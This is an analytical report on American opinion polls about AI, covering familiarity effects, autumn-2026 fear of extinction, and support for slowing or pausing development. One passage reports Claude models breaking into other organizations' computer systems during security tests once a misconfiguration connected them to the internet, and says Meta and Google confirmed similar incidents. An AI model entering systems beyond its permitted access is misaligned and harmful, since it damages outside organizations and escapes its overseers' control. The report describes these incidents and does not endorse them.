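Some good evidence suggests that familiarity with AI improves people's opinion of it, especially of its benefits. In experiments by Haslberger and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, people thought better of AI after using it, and random assignment rules out the possibility that the users already liked it more. Companies and governments that want to show people how AI could help them are likely to do better by letting them try it on a real task than by telling them about it.

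It is less clear that experience reduces people's sense of risk. In *LLMs for health* (2026), a study of attitudes toward using chatbots for health questions, people who had heard of chatbots but not used them rated the benefits 0.42 points lower on the study's scale than users did. Perceived risk varied with other traits, and was higher among people with more education and among people on the political left. This fits Annenberg's finding that frequent users and non-users differed more in their hopes than in their fears.

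Many frequent AI users share the fears about jobs, privacy and data centers, so these fears do not depend on being unfamiliar with AI. People would not learn what a chatbot's maker does with their data, or whether a data center will raise their electricity bill, by using the chatbot more. Stronger privacy rules or evidence about bills might reassure them.

Haslberger and colleagues' experiment supports parts of both views. Using ChatGPT made people less worried about AI as a threat to humanity, so experience can reduce some fears about AI's effects on society. But it also made them more supportive of progressive social policies, without making them more afraid for their own jobs. The researchers suggest that people who expected to gain from AI also realized that others might lose, and wanted the government to help those who did.

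## Fear of catastrophe and support for slowing down, autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, after people at AI companies again warned of catastrophe, several pollsters asked Americans how much danger AI posed to humanity.

### Break-ins and a resignation

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents with their own models.

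On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes what followed. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and soon called such fears a hoax.

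As in 2023, the most prominent warnings came from people who build AI, so people can work closely with the technology and still fear it. But those who gave the warnings chose to speak out and may not be typical. The experts Pew surveyed in 2024 were less likely than the public to expect AI to cause major harm.

In a YouGov survey in March 2026, 43% of people who had ever worked in technology were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. People who had worked in technology were also more likely to say they were not concerned (51% against 45%), because more of them gave a definite answer. The survey is only a rough guide to opinion in the wider industry, because the question covered any technology, not only AI, and a phone company's salesperson could count as having worked in technology.

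### Concern, risk and likelihood

The share of Americans who seem to fear a catastrophe ranges from 27% to 73%, depending largely on what the pollster asks. The highest figure comes from the poll that Quinnipiac University published on September 30, in which 38% were "very concerned" and 35% "somewhat concerned". Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on September 13–15, with a margin of error of ±2.2 points. The lowest comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, which Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The table adds the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, and a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News that SmarterArticles cites.

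| Survey | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Their concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Yahoo News, October 2025 | The likelihood that AI would destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
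| ABC News, October 2026 | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | The likelihood that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. A homeowner may buy fire insurance while expecting the house never to burn down. Quinnipiac's wording also made it easy to express concern, because respondents only had to worry that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. Some probably answered based on how bad the outcome would be, and others based on how likely they thought it was.

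"Risk" and "likely" don't correspond to fixed probabilities either. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 15% could reasonably tell Quinnipiac they were very concerned, call the risk "high" in the ABC poll, and tell The Argument that extinction was not likely.

The polls' results are closer for strong concern than for totals that include milder worries. In the Politico poll, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity and 20% saw a significant risk, for a total of 37%. Similarly, 38% were very concerned in Quinnipiac's poll and 33% saw a high risk in ABC's. The questions differ too much for this similarity to prove anything, but it suggests that about a third of Americans took the danger very seriously in the autumn.

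Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, claims much more than the Politico results support. The pollster asked how large the risk was, not how people felt about it, and the majority depends on counting the 26% who called the risk moderate. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

The results on likelihood are hard to reconcile, since 53% expected catastrophe in one survey and 27% in another. The Argument surveyed registered voters and Yahoo surveyed all adults, but that difference is unlikely to explain a 26-point gap. "Destroy humanity" may suggest something short of extinction, such as the collapse of civilization. Large figures on this subject date back to at least 2023, when Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* reported that 61% believed AI *could* threaten civilization.

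### Extinction compared with nearer dangers

Americans were much more likely to see a high risk of hacking or job losses than of extinction. ABC News asked in the same way about several possible consequences of AI's growth, so its answers are easier to compare than those of different pollsters. The table gives the share who saw a "high risk" of each.

| Possible consequence | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
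|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Most respondents presumably took "high risk" to mean "likely", and people can already picture ways that many jobs could disappear. A lower figure for extinction therefore does not mean that people would mind it less.

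Hacking ranked first in ABC's poll, which was taken soon after several companies admitted that their models had broken into outside systems. The news may have made hacking easier to imagine, but ABC published no earlier answers to compare these with.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. Misuse worried more people than loss of control even after a summer of news about models acting in ways their makers had not intended. The answers don't separate fear of catastrophe from fear of lesser harms, though, because a person could also use AI to cause a catastrophe.

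Far more people also worry about privacy than about extinction when asked about both on the same scale. In YouGov's March survey, 83% were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on personal privacy and 84% about its effect on misinformation, about twice the share concerned about the end of the human race. In an April Fox News poll (Balara, 2026), 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, while 56% thought it hurt American job creation and 21% thought it helped. Nearly equal shares thought AI hurt them personally (30%) and helped them personally (26%).

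### Answering a question and having a priority

People who call extinction likely when asked about it may rarely think about it otherwise. In The Argument's survey, only 6% of voters chose AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% chose AI and thought extinction likely, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not choose AI. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who chose AI must therefore have had other reasons, which could include jobs or data centers.

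Jain's phrase "don't care" is too strong. Voters could choose only two problems, so a voter who ranked AI third would look the same as one who never thought about it. Voters may also choose problems that affect them now or that they think politicians can solve.

SmarterArticles takes the small response to the September warnings as a sign that people don't hold this fear as they hold other convictions. But its main evidence dates from before September. It cites a march in London on February 28, where about 300 people attended what the organizers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety, and notes that AI was missing from the worries Gallup measured in March. However, Gallup asked people to rate a list of 16 subjects, so they could not raise any others. An open question, which lets people name problems in their own words, would be a much better test.

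Americans were already organizing against AI by protesting against data centers. A proposed data center gives opponents a local decision to fight and a deadline for fighting it, but people worried about extinction have no obvious equivalent.

The Associated Press interviewed some participants in another September poll. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose first concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks on the highway day and night. One interview can't show what most people would say, but it is closer to an unprompted answer than any of the percentages above.

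### Did the September warnings change opinion?

To tell whether the warnings changed opinion, pollsters need to ask the same question before and after them, and few have. Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI cover only a single moment. SmarterArticles cites 53% in the Yahoo survey and 63% in the Politico one, then reports that belief in the danger "rose on cue". But Yahoo's pollster asked how likely destruction was and Politico's asked how large the risk was, so the ten-point difference is not evidence of a rise.

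| Repeated question | Before | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more good than harm in my day-to-day life | 34% (March 2026) | 34% |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |

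Answers to Quinnipiac's repeated question did not change by more than chance could explain. The sharp worsening between April 2025 and March 2026 did not continue. But people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their lives worse in the near term, so this question could easily have missed an effect of the warnings.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a 19-point rise among liberals since 2023, which may have happened at any time in those three years. Some of the rise may also come from people who began or stopped calling themselves liberal. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and moderates' level of worry did not change, the rise would add roughly five points to the national figure.

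Liberals may have become receptive to warnings of catastrophe before September. In August, the research firm Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI, including an argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Trump's later dismissal of the danger gave conservatives a further reason to doubt it, but YouGov's figures for them were flat over the whole period.

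YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey for The Economist on September 18–21, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". YouGov also described Britons as increasingly worried after that week's warnings. Such a rise in concern would be compatible with Quinnipiac's steady result if people came to see the risks as more serious without expecting any difference in their own daily lives.

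Anger and worry about AI had already been rising. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. A high reading in late September may therefore reflect the trend of the previous two years more than the events of the previous two weeks. Pew last asked its question about concern and excitement in June, too early to show any effect of those two weeks.

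### Were frequent users less afraid?

The published autumn poll results compare political parties and sometimes age groups, but not frequent AI users and non-users. It is therefore unknown whether the gap Annenberg found in the summer extends to fear of extinction.

In Annenberg's summer survey, 21% of adults were non-users, and in Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival. Even if every non-user was concerned, the other 52% of adults who were concerned must have been users, which is about two-thirds of all users (52 divided by 79). The same calculation is less informative for frequent users, who are only 34% of adults. It shows only that at least a fifth of them must have been concerned.

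The closest direct evidence is from August, the month before Coxon resigned, when 48% of daily users told Rutgers they were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. However, Rutgers asked about worry in general, and in Annenberg's survey frequent users were less likely than non-users to call AI's effects "very negative". Frequent users may have been as likely as other people to be concerned about human survival but less likely to be very concerned.

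### Hopes in the same polls

Many Americans still expected AI to do some good. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a September poll with YouGov, reports optimism about scientific advances alongside worry about jobs. Most people also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and pessimism outweighed optimism overall. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71% said AI companies were trying to encourage scientific and medical advances, while 78% said the companies wanted to replace human workers.

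In the ABC poll, 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, about the same as the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction. The 34% seems low, because AI was already making everyday tasks easier for many people. In the Yahoo survey a year earlier, 85% of chatbot users had called chatbots at least somewhat helpful. Some of ABC's respondents may have been judging what further growth of AI would add, and others may have found AI helpful but thought "big" was too strong a word.

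### Slowing down or stopping

Most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly, but fewer wanted it to stop. The Associated Press and NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from a random panel on September 24–28, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. Fewer people chose the middle answer than in the summer surveys about AI as a whole, so opinion on its pace seems less hesitant.

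More people choose to stop AI development when a poll doesn't offer slowing down as an option. The Politico poll asked respondents to choose between pausing development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it for its benefits. They preferred a pause by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. If respondents to the two polls held similar views, more than a third of those who preferred slowing down would choose a pause when continuing was the only other option.

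Support for a pause was higher among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 than among Trump voters. In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters favored a pause and 28% wanted development to continue, according to Landymore. Among Trump voters, 44% favored a pause and 40% wanted development to continue, even though Trump opposed slowing down.

Questions that mention safety draw particularly large majorities. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 81% thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% thought the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). A year earlier, Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, asked 2,000 adults to choose between government oversight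 and faster progress. Of these, 54% chose oversight, 23% chose faster progress, and 23% were unsure. "Safety" is harder to oppose than "government oversight", so the larger majority in 2026 is not good evidence that opinion shifted.

These questions also leave out most of the possible downsides of slowing down. Trump's main objection was that China would gain an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll, about 80% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Respondents could call both goals important, so their answers do not show which they would choose if they believed they could not have both.

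Support for independent standards coexists with distrust of AI company leaders. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in them. Yet in the Politico poll, about half thought AI leaders sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Someone can believe that an executive sincerely fears a product and still not trust him to decide how quickly to build it.

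Many supporters of slowing down did not see a high risk of extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, while 33% in ABC's poll saw a high risk of extinction. If both figures are right, at least 44% of adults wanted slower development without seeing such a risk. Engagious similarly found in its August tests that people supported six AI policies, such as requiring a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

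In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organized the pause letter, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. The institute campaigns for such policies, and respondents could agree with both proposals without choosing between them. Even so, many Americans already wanted AI companies to slow down almost a year before Amodei called for it.
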